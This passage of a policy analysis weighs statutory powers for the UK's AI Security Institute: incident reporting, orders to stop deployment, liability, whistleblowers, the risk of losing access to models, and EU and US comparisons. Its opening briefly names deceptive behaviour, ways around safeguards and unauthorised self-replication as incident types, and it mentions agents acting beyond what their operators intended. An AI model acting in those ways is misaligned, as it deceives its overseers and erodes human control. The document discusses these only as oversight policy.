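The cyber bill would not create one either, because it would not normally require a developer to report an agent's misbehaviour in a laboratory.

A broader duty could cover what the business committee asked about in September: deceptive behaviour, ways around safeguards, unauthorised replication (a model copying itself without permission) and evidence that human control may be failing. Unauthorised replication would be fairly easy to define, but deceptive behaviour would be harder because models mislead people in small ways all the time. Automated monitoring at Anthropic already flags far more records than the company's staff look at. If every flag counted as an incident, the body receiving the reports could not read them all. Counting only incidents that a person had confirmed would give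 companies a reason to look at fewer records.

### A power to restrict or stop deployment

The committee wants the government to be able to act when its own assessment of a model differs from the company's. With that power, a minister could have told Anthropic in June 2026 to fix particular flaws AISI had found before releasing Mythos 5 and Fable 5.

In its summary, the committee does not say who would give such an order, but it does say that decisions about the risks society should accept "must ultimately rest with Government, accountable to Parliament". This seems to rule out leaving the final decision to AISI's scientists. The order could come from a minister, or from a regulator applying limits that ministers had set and Parliament had approved.

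Whoever holds the power to stop a release would need a definition of unacceptable risk to apply, so the seventh item on the committee's list depends heavily on the first. AISI can tell a minister that a model gives useful help with a particular step in making a weapon, but someone has to decide how much help is too much. Without that decision, an order to stop a release would be hard to defend in court.

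The power to stop a model would have very little effect after release if the developer had published its weights, because they can't be recalled. A model that runs only on its developer's own computers can be withdrawn quickly, as Anthropic showed within a day of the American ban in June. The committee treats published weights as a separate gap and is particularly concerned about Chinese developers, whose open-weight models are cheap and easy to adopt and could become widely embedded in the British economy.

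### Internal use, liability and whistleblowers

Less than three weeks after the committee agreed its report, AISI's leaders wrote to Burnham about companies using AI to build their next models, which makes the fourth gap look more important. But controls on internal use would be the most intrusive part of a new law, because they would give the state a say in how a company runs its own research, often in another country.

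The committee's concern about liability overlaps with that of the Joint Committee on Human Rights, which found that large developers have "far too much freedom" to pass liability on to the organisations that use their systems. Those organisations are often smaller and less able to find or prevent a fault. Clearer liability would give people a way to get compensation and developers a financial reason to be careful. It would do less about the worst risks, because no company could pay for a catastrophe.

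British law already protects workers who report crimes, breaches of legal duties and dangers to health and safety. But a developer's employee may be worried about something that breaks no law, such as a rushed test. Employees may also have a lot of money at stake. When Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company, although he expected to lose his shares as a result. He worked in the United States, as most frontier researchers do, so a British whistleblowing law would probably not have helped him.

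### The five approaches

The committee thinks no single kind of law will be enough. It proposes five approaches that "may be necessary" together: targeted rules for known risks, a statutory duty on developers to prevent harm, a framework of digital rights, criminal penalties for misusing models, and an international convention.

Targeted rules could include most of the powers relevant to AISI, such as access and incident reporting, but they would only cover risks that someone had anticipated.

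A general duty to prevent harm could cover risks that nobody had foreseen. The closest British model is probably the Health and Safety at Work Act 1974, which makes employers protect people from risks "so far as is reasonably practicable". Parliament did not have to amend that duty each time a factory bought a new kind of machine. In a prosecution, the employer has to prove that it could not reasonably have done more. A similar AI law would address ministers' old worry that a bill would soon be out of date. But companies and courts would need some idea of what a reasonable developer does, and accepted practice in frontier AI changes every few months. A court would also usually judge whether a developer had acted reasonably only after something had gone wrong.

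Digital rights would give people protections and remedies, for instance when a system treats them unfairly, but they have little to do with AISI's testing. Criminal penalties for misuse would deter some people from using a model to plan an attack, though much of this is already illegal. The penalties would not help with the summer's incidents, in which agents did things their operators had not intended and there was often no malicious user to prosecute.

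The committee wants the convention because it accepts that the companies behind most of the advanced models are based in the United States and China, beyond the reach of British law. It published a call for evidence on the subject with its report. A convention is usually a treaty, which binds the states that ratify it, so the committee is asking for something firmer than the "Manchester Compact" that Burnham wants G20 leaders to agree in 2027. The committee is also aiming for 2027.

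The committee also wants the government to publish a strategy explaining how existing, proposed and new laws would fit together. This would be the easiest recommendation for ministers to accept, because it requires only a document. It would still be useful, because responsibility for AI is spread across several departments and nobody has explained how the cyber bill relates to any later law.

### Protecting AISI's cooperation and its staff

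The committee credits AISI's success to voluntary cooperation and access to talent, and says both "must be protected and strengthened". It evidently sees legal powers as an addition to the present arrangement. AISI and developers could still agree the terms of most testing, and the powers would matter when they failed to agree. This is plausible, but it depends on how developers would react to the powers.

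The talent may be harder to keep. The committee says Britain must "retain, resource and constantly refresh" its capabilities at the frontier, and the committee's own witness list shows the difficulty. Irving had left AISI and was chief scientist of a new organisation, Resolution. Anthropic had hired Booth-Smith from government and given a global lobbying role to Matt Clifford, whose action plan led ministers to promise a statutory AISI in January 2025. In her September letter, Onwurah called Clifford's intention to remain chair of ARIA, the public research agency, "a clear conflict of interest".

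A statute alone would do little about the staffing problem. It could make AISI's future more secure, which might persuade some people to stay, but it would not raise salaries to the companies' level. Ministers could raise pay or speed up recruitment without an Act. New legal duties might make the problem worse if researchers had to spend time preparing evidence for appeals.

### What remains open

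The committee states that AISI "is not a regulator". In its summary, it neither proposes making AISI one nor chooses another enforcer, so Parliament would still have to decide whether to keep testing and enforcement separate.

The summary also sets no capability threshold, so it is unclear how many companies the duties would apply to. It gives no date for a bill, although the committee says the report is mainly about what the government should do at home in the short and medium term. The convention is a long-term way to deal with foreign developers. Until there is one, Britain could threaten to keep a company out of its market, as Byrne himself has argued, but this would not work against a developer that gives its models away.

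### The response so far

The government had not published a formal reply by early December. The closest it came was Burnham's evidence on 30 November, when he set out his four principles for AI. Byrne told him that they "echo a lot of the principles" in the committee's report, according to the transcript Byrne published.

Byrne is right about incident reporting and independent verification, which are in both the committee's recommendations and Burnham's principles. But Burnham did not offer a statutory power of access or say who could order a company to stop, and his principles do not mention liability or whistleblowers. He said the principles came from his conversations with companies, AISI and other leaders.

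Ministers are unlikely to accept the recommendations on access and safety evidence in full, since Jonathan Reynolds rejected a testing law on 6 December. They could more easily agree to incident reporting, which Burnham has already endorsed and Narayan is considering in a limited form for essential services.

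## Would legal powers strengthen the institute or cost it access?

That depends on which powers AISI gets. A duty on developers to report incidents or hand over test results would probably have little effect on its access, because frontier developers already work under similar rules elsewhere. A power to delay releases is riskier, since it could lead companies to launch in the United States first and show AISI their models later than they do now. Jonathan Reynolds, the business secretary, has argued against any compulsory testing on the grounds that AISI could lose access.

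### The government's argument

Reynolds argued on the BBC's *Sunday with Laura Kuenssberg* on 6 December 2026 that it would be counterproductive to take a legal step against frontier AI and find that Britain had "lost access to the frontier models". He said the most advanced models come from the United States and then, after a delay, from China, so this was "not something any one country could pass a law for". When asked on the programme about forcing companies to submit models for independent testing, he gave the same answer (Faisal, 2026, *UK Rejects New Law to Slow Frontier AI*). He thought people wanted "emotionally satisfying" steps, but said it was "not as easy" as passing a law and watching the risks go away (Corbett, 2026, *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away*).

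Officials also fear that a new regulator could cause AISI to lose its early access to American tools, according to a Guardian report cited in *UK business secretary rejects AI law over access to frontier models* (Constantin, 2026).

The argument is stronger than the version Reynolds had time to give on television. AISI's early access is already useful. It recently found that two OpenAI tools could break its hardest hacking test in five hours, which British defenders would want to know before criminals have the same tools. Defenders also need the models themselves. Smith, arguing against the AI clause in the cyber bill, cited a flaw that someone had found that week, using OpenAI's tools, in PHP, a programming language that experts think about 70% of websites use. A testing law would risk leaving Britain with less knowledge of the models and worse defences against them, and a British minister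 still could not stop a company in California from training or releasing one.

Reynolds was answering two different proposals, though. One was a law to slow down frontier AI, which Britain cannot do alone. The other was a law requiring companies to allow testing of their models, which need not slow anything down by more than a few weeks. His argument fits the first much better. By also rejecting compulsory testing, Reynolds appears to have ruled out an option that Narayan had kept open in September.

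The access argument also combines several predictions, and the evidence is stronger for some than for others. Companies might stop showing AISI their models or stop selling them in Britain, the US government might object, and the law might achieve little even if none of this happened.

### Would companies stop showing AISI their models?

If an Act required companies to give AISI access, refusing would be illegal. A company would have to comply, accept the penalty or leave the British market, so an outright refusal is less likely than officials reportedly fear. The bigger dangers are that AISI would get models later than it does now, and that companies would give it only what the Act required.

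Timing is the more serious of the two. At present, a developer that cooperates gives AISI a model before launching it anywhere. If Parliament banned the sale of untested models in Britain, a developer could launch in the United States, give AISI the model the same day, and start selling it to British customers two weeks later, when the tests were finished. The developer would have obeyed the law, but AISI would have lost its early warning, and a hacker abroad could have been using the model for those two weeks. Parliament could instead require access a fixed time before release anywhere in the world, but that would regulate what an American company does in America, and the US government would be much more likely to object.

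An Act can require a company to provide a version of its model without safeguards, but it can't easily make the company's engineers answer questions quickly or mention a weakness that nobody asked about.

Some evidence suggests that companies would put up with a law. Peter Kyle told Parliament in November 2024 that testing before release would become compulsory, and AISI's access improved over the next eighteen months. OpenAI has since asked for binding rules, and Andy Burnham reported that some people in the leading companies thought intervention was needed. This evidence is only moderately good, because companies may have cooperated in the hope of making a law unnecessary, in which case passing one would remove that incentive.

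Supporters of legislation reply that the voluntary system has already failed. In May 2024, the Commons science committee raised concerns about reports that AISI could not get some models before release (Computer Weekly). Greg Clark, then its chair, wanted the next government to "publicly name" developers that did not submit their models, according to Wired-Gov. Access improved after that until September 2026, when Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without showing it to AISI.

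That release shows that Britain can lose access even without passing a law. But it is weak evidence for a law, because Anthropic had limited the model to American organisations, so a British Act covering models sold in Britain would not have applied to it.

### Would companies withhold their products from Britain?

The best evidence is *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation. GovAI listed 375 releases of large language models by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. It compared each US release date with those in the EU and the UK, and used public sources to work out the most likely reason for any gap.

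They found that, of 375 releases over eight years, companies had delayed or withheld 7% in the UK (about 26) and 11% in the EU (about 41). Meta accounted for a disproportionate share, delaying or withholding about 15% of its releases in the UK and 26% in the EU.

Most of these were probably not the models Reynolds is worried about losing. The researchers also found that the UK never had to wait for the model that ranked highest on a capabilities index at the time. The EU waited once, for 71 days, for the web version of Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus, though European software developers could use the model from the first day. Delays became less common over time. In the first five months of 2026 there were none for publicly released models, although companies restricted several specialised models to selected organisations.

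GovAI tentatively blamed regulation for 56 of the 68 delays and non-releases, a total that seems to count the EU and the UK separately. This supports part of the government's case, because companies hold products back for legal reasons. But the main cause was data protection law, especially the rules on training models with personal data. Products that handled images, sound or live video had more trouble than text products. GovAI found no strong evidence that the EU's AI Act had delayed anything. *GDPR — not AI Act — delayed release of frontier AI in Europe* (Figueiredo, 2026) reported this as the main finding.

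The UK and the EU have similar data protection laws, yet the EU had more delays. The researchers think this is likely because European regulators enforced the law more aggressively and took longer to explain how it applied to language models. If they are right, uncertainty about what a rule means deters companies at least as much as the rule itself. Parliament could reduce that uncertainty by setting a clear threshold and a time limit for tests. Language may also explain some of the gap, since a company that launches in English has less left to do for Britain than for Poland.

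The study cannot show what a British testing law would do, because neither the UK nor the EU was enforcing a frontier AI law during the period it covers. The causes it lists are also judgements based on public statements, and a company with an unfinished product may prefer to blame a regulator. The researchers measured when customers got a model, which is not direct evidence of when AISI did. Smith cites the 7% as evidence that "regulatory friction" already delays British access. She is right about the past, but a duty to let officials test a model is very different from a rule about the personal data used to train it.

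Individual cases suggest that companies threaten to leave a market more readily than they actually leave. In March 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy, changed its privacy information and controls, and restored access within about four weeks. That May its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company might stop operating in the EU if it could not comply with the coming AI Act, but a few days later he said it had no plans to leave.

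Apple is a better example for Reynolds. In February 2025, after the British government reportedly secretly demanded access to encrypted data, Apple withdrew its strongest form of cloud encryption from British users instead of weakening it. The company thought compliance would damage the product for everyone. A frontier developer might think the same of a demand for a copy of its model's weights, but probably not of two weeks of testing on its own computers.

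Constantin reports that Liam Byrne, the Labour chair of the business committee, replied that Parliament can still set the terms for AI sold in Britain. This is legally correct, and Parliament does it for cars and medicines made abroad. The answer is less complete in practice, because Parliament would have to threaten to keep British hospitals and banks from using the best models. Ministers would find it hard to carry out that threat against a model everyone else already had, and companies would know it. The threat is more convincing when the duty is so easy to meet that no sensible company would give up British customers to avoid it.

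### The EU's enforcement powers

The European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models since 2 August 2026, a year after the rules began to apply. It can demand documents from a developer and, if these are not enough, test the model. It can tell a developer to reduce a serious risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. It can fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers must tell the Commission when a model is going to cross the Act's computing threshold, but they do not need its approval before release.

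The EU's powers are only four months old, too recent for a disputed case to have gone from a first request for documents to a fine and an appeal. Developers also have until August 2027 to make models released before August 2025 comply with the rules. So the EU does not yet offer much evidence about how companies behave when a regulator uses these powers against them.

In 2025 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the European Commission's code of practice, which commits them to assess their models' most serious risks and report on them to the Commission's AI Office. Meta refused to sign, though it still has to obey the EU's AI Act. All four companies continued to release models in Europe. If Britain asked for much the same documents, these companies would have little extra work to do. Faisal reports that officials do not want to copy the EU's law, but they could still adopt a few of its duties.

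Legal powers also do not guarantee access to a model before its release. Europe had a frontier AI law and Britain did not, but neither saw Mythos 5.1 before it came out in September.

### How far British law already reaches abroad

Reynolds said Britain relies on rules for particular industries. EconoTimes' *Reynolds Says Britain Relies on Sector-Based AI Oversight* (2026) names two of the regulators that enforce them, the Information Commissioner's Office and the communications regulator, Ofcom. Both already apply British law to foreign companies, so it is hard for him to argue that legal duties on overseas developers are futile in general.

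The Online Safety Act 2023 covers social networks, search engines and other online services with a link to the UK, wherever they are based. A service has a link if it has a significant number of UK users, treats the UK as a target market, or can be used in the UK and poses a material risk of significant harm to people there. Ofcom can demand information and fine companies up to £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. In serious cases it can ask a court to make payment companies stop dealing with a service, or make internet providers block it.

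Large companies have mostly complied. When the Act's rules on protecting children came into force in July 2025, Reddit, Discord and X introduced age checks for British users. Pornhub did too, but in February 2026 its owner, Aylo, closed its sites to new British users, complaining that rivals were ignoring the law. Few ministers would have regretted that decision, but it is an example of a foreign company restricting a service because of a British Act.

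Ofcom has had much less success with companies that have no business in Britain to lose. In October 2025 it fined the American message board 4chan £20,000 for ignoring its requests for information. 4chan refused to pay and had already sued Ofcom in an American court, arguing that a British regulator had no authority over it.

In January 2026 Ofcom opened an investigation into X after its chatbot, Grok, produced sexualised images of real people. Within days X had restricted Grok's ability to edit such images. Ofcom's investigation was only part of the pressure, because Indonesia and Malaysia had temporarily blocked Grok and officials in California were also investigating. Still, xAI, the frontier developer that makes Grok, changed its product without leaving Britain.

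Data protection law has reached further, though slowly. In May 2022 the Information Commissioner's Office fined Clearview AI, an American facial recognition company, about £7.5 million for collecting pictures of people in Britain from the internet. Clearview had no British office or customers. A tribunal overturned the fine in 2023 because it thought the law did not cover the company's work for foreign police forces. In October 2025 a higher tribunal disagreed and sent the case back. The two sides were still arguing over the regulator's jurisdiction more than three years after the fine, which is too slow for a model that its developer will replace within months.

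OpenAI and Anthropic look more like Reddit than 4chan or Clearview, because they have London offices and many paying British customers, and they hope to sell to the government. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London. A British Act could therefore bind the companies whose models AISI most often tests. It would be much harder to enforce against a developer in China that publishes its weights and sells nothing in Britain.

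### Would Washington object?

This is the most convincing part of the government's argument. In August 2025 Donald Trump threatened tariffs and restrictions on exports of American chips and other protected technology against countries whose digital taxes or regulations discriminated against American technology companies. That same month Tulsi Gabbard, then his director of national intelligence, announced that Britain had agreed to drop its demand in the Apple dispute after months of American pressure, though the British government reportedly made a narrower demand later.

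*Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that the US federal government has actively opposed attempts by American states to regulate frontier AI. The administration is therefore unlikely to welcome a similar British law.

But the American government is not simply hostile to testing, and has its own arrangements to review powerful models before release. The American executive order sets up a voluntary framework for developers to submit them, although one peer overstated it as "compelling" developers to do so when the Lords debated AI regulation in June 2026 (Westminster Brief). Even so, the Commerce Department's ban on Anthropic's models that month showed what could happen to a company that the government was unhappy with. Trump has also talked about "guardrails", as Burnham reminded MPs in November.

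A British law would need to deal with two possible American objections. Trade officials may complain that it burdens American companies. Security officials may object to a foreign government seeing a model before they have finished with it, as they did in September. Narrow duties that apply equally to every developer would help with the trade objection but not the security one.

Parliament could exempt a company from giving AISI access when the company's own government forbids it. Companies would then avoid conflicting legal demands, but AISI would lose access in the cases where it most needed a legal right to it. Without the exemption, an American company would almost certainly obey the US government and break British law. GovAI similarly suggested that American national security concerns may now be a greater barrier to European access than regulation.

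So a British Act could fix a disagreement between AISI and a company, but one between London and Washington would still take diplomacy.

### What could one country's law achieve?

Reynolds is right that Britain cannot make frontier AI safe by itself, and few supporters of a testing law claim that it can. Their more modest aim is for the government to know what a model can do before people in Britain start using it. Britain can achieve some of that alone, even if the model goes on sale in California on schedule.

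In a speech at the Doha Forum the day before Reynolds's interview, the head of MI6, Blaise Metreweli, called for developers everywhere to give independent researchers access to advanced models before release. She compared this with safety assessment in aviation and medicine, according to Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026). The article does not report her asking for a British Act, so she and Reynolds may agree more than the headlines suggest. But Britain was already relying on appeals to developers when Anthropic released Mythos 5.1.

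Byrne also replies that a group of countries could act together. This is a better answer to Reynolds than pointing to Parliament's power over the British market. A company might give up British sales for a month to avoid a test, but giving up sales in Britain, France, Japan and Canada at once would cost far more. The countries could accept each other's results, so that a developer went through only one set of tests. Cavanaugh and Camilleri count ten other countries that have set up organisations like AISI, often with British help, so the group would already have some testers.

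The group would be hard to keep together. Each government would be tempted to offer a company lighter treatment in return for early access or a new data centre. Some members would have to trust another country's testers with results that bear on their own security. Without the United States, the group would face the same problem as Britain alone whenever American officials wanted a model kept at home. Krasodomski (2026), in *How the UK should push for safer AI*, argues that Britain can use its G20 presidency to lead on global guardrails but needs both the United States and China on board.

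But a smaller group could start without waiting for the G20. Business Quarter reports that Burnham has not ruled out introducing protections before international talks finish. That is hard to reconcile with Reynolds's claim that no single country could pass such a law, unless Burnham has something weaker in mind.

Reynolds's long-term answer is "sovereign capability", meaning British companies that can supply some of the AI the country needs. He also wants more data centres in Britain. If this worked, it would weaken the access argument, because Britain would have less to lose from an American company's refusal. But it would take years, and in December 2026 Britain had no developer to match OpenAI or Anthropic apart from Google's DeepMind.

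### Effects on AISI's staff, candour and independence

Cavanaugh and Camilleri note that AISI has recruited good people despite paying less than private companies. An Act would not close the pay gap, but it could give AISI more freedom to set salaries by making it a separate body whose staff were not civil servants. The Treasury usually keeps some control over senior pay in such bodies.

Parliament could also fund AISI through an annual levy on frontier developers, just as the Financial Conduct Authority is funded by charging the banks and insurers it regulates. Metreweli contrasted AISI's funding of £80 million a year with more than £2 trillion of annual spending on AI worldwide. (AISI's own figure in June was £66 million.) Even a tiny levy would make a difference. A levy would also be safer than the fees companies pay to private auditors, because a company that disliked AISI's findings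 could not take its money elsewhere.

It is harder to predict whether AISI's researchers would want to work for a more powerful body. Some might prefer one whose findings have consequences. Others joined to do frontier research and would leave if they spent their days on legal notices, or if companies stopped showing them unfinished work. Even a few resignations would matter to an institute of AISI's size.

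Companies would be least open with AISI if it were also the enforcer, but Parliament could give enforcement to another body. Legislation could also protect companies' confidential information better than a memorandum can. Officials at the Financial Conduct Authority commit a crime if they disclose a firm's confidential information without authority. Frontier developers might be more open with AISI if the same rule applied to its staff.

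Companies are not fully open under the voluntary system either. In November, Anthropic redacted much of the evidence in METR's report, saying that publishing it could speed up other developers' work. The reason may have been sincere, but an evaluator that depends on a company's permission is in a poor position to challenge it. With a legal right to the same data, AISI could at least check whether a redaction was justified and tell ministers.

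AISI's independence from companies would probably improve for the same reason. There is no evidence that its leaders have softened a finding to keep their access to the next model, but the voluntary arrangement puts pressure on them to do so. Taylor (2026), in *The UK's AI Security Institute*, describes the institute as "treading a delicate path" as calls for regulation grow. Its independence from ministers might weaken, however, because a minister with the power to block releases would care much more about what AISI's tests found and might put pressure on the people running them.

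### Which powers put access most at risk

Making AISI a statutory body carries almost no risk to access, because it requires nothing of companies. Letting AISI name developers that refuse testing, roughly as the science committee proposed in 2024, carries only slightly more risk. It might annoy a company that wanted to refuse quietly, but that company was not giving AISI access anyway.

Mandatory incident reporting would also pose little risk to AISI's access. The EU's AI Act already requires developers of the most powerful models to report serious incidents, and California passed a law in 2025 requiring large frontier developers to report critical ones to the state. It is hard to imagine a company giving up British customers to avoid sending the UK a report it was already writing for the EU. The same goes for a power to demand safety documents and the results of completed tests, provided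 AISI can keep them secure.

A right to test finished models falls in the middle. Companies already allow this testing voluntarily, so the burden is familiar. The right would be useful against a developer that stopped cooperating for its own reasons. The main danger is that companies would start to offer only the access the law requires. Parliament could reduce that danger by leaving the voluntary arrangements in place and allowing AISI to use the power only after a company had refused.

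A duty to submit every model before release carries a greater risk of reducing the institute's access, mostly because companies could launch elsewhere first. A short, fixed testing period would reduce that risk, as would accepting a joint test with the American institute.

The objection about access is strongest against a power to delay or stop a release. A company could not predict how long an order would last, and British customers could lose a model that was available everywhere else. Even the threat of an order could lead a developer to release its models in Britain last. These risks are a reason to reserve the power for extreme cases and not to give it to AISI. In an extreme case, though, ministers might well prefer to lose access to the model.

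Parliament would have little leverage over a model that a company develops in California and uses only internally, because there would be no British sale to block. American officials would probably regard a demand for access as a foreign government asking for their country's most sensitive technology. Yet AISI's leaders warned Burnham in November about this internal use of AI. Whatever Parliament does, AISI will probably have to rely on agreement with the developers and the US government for access to these models.
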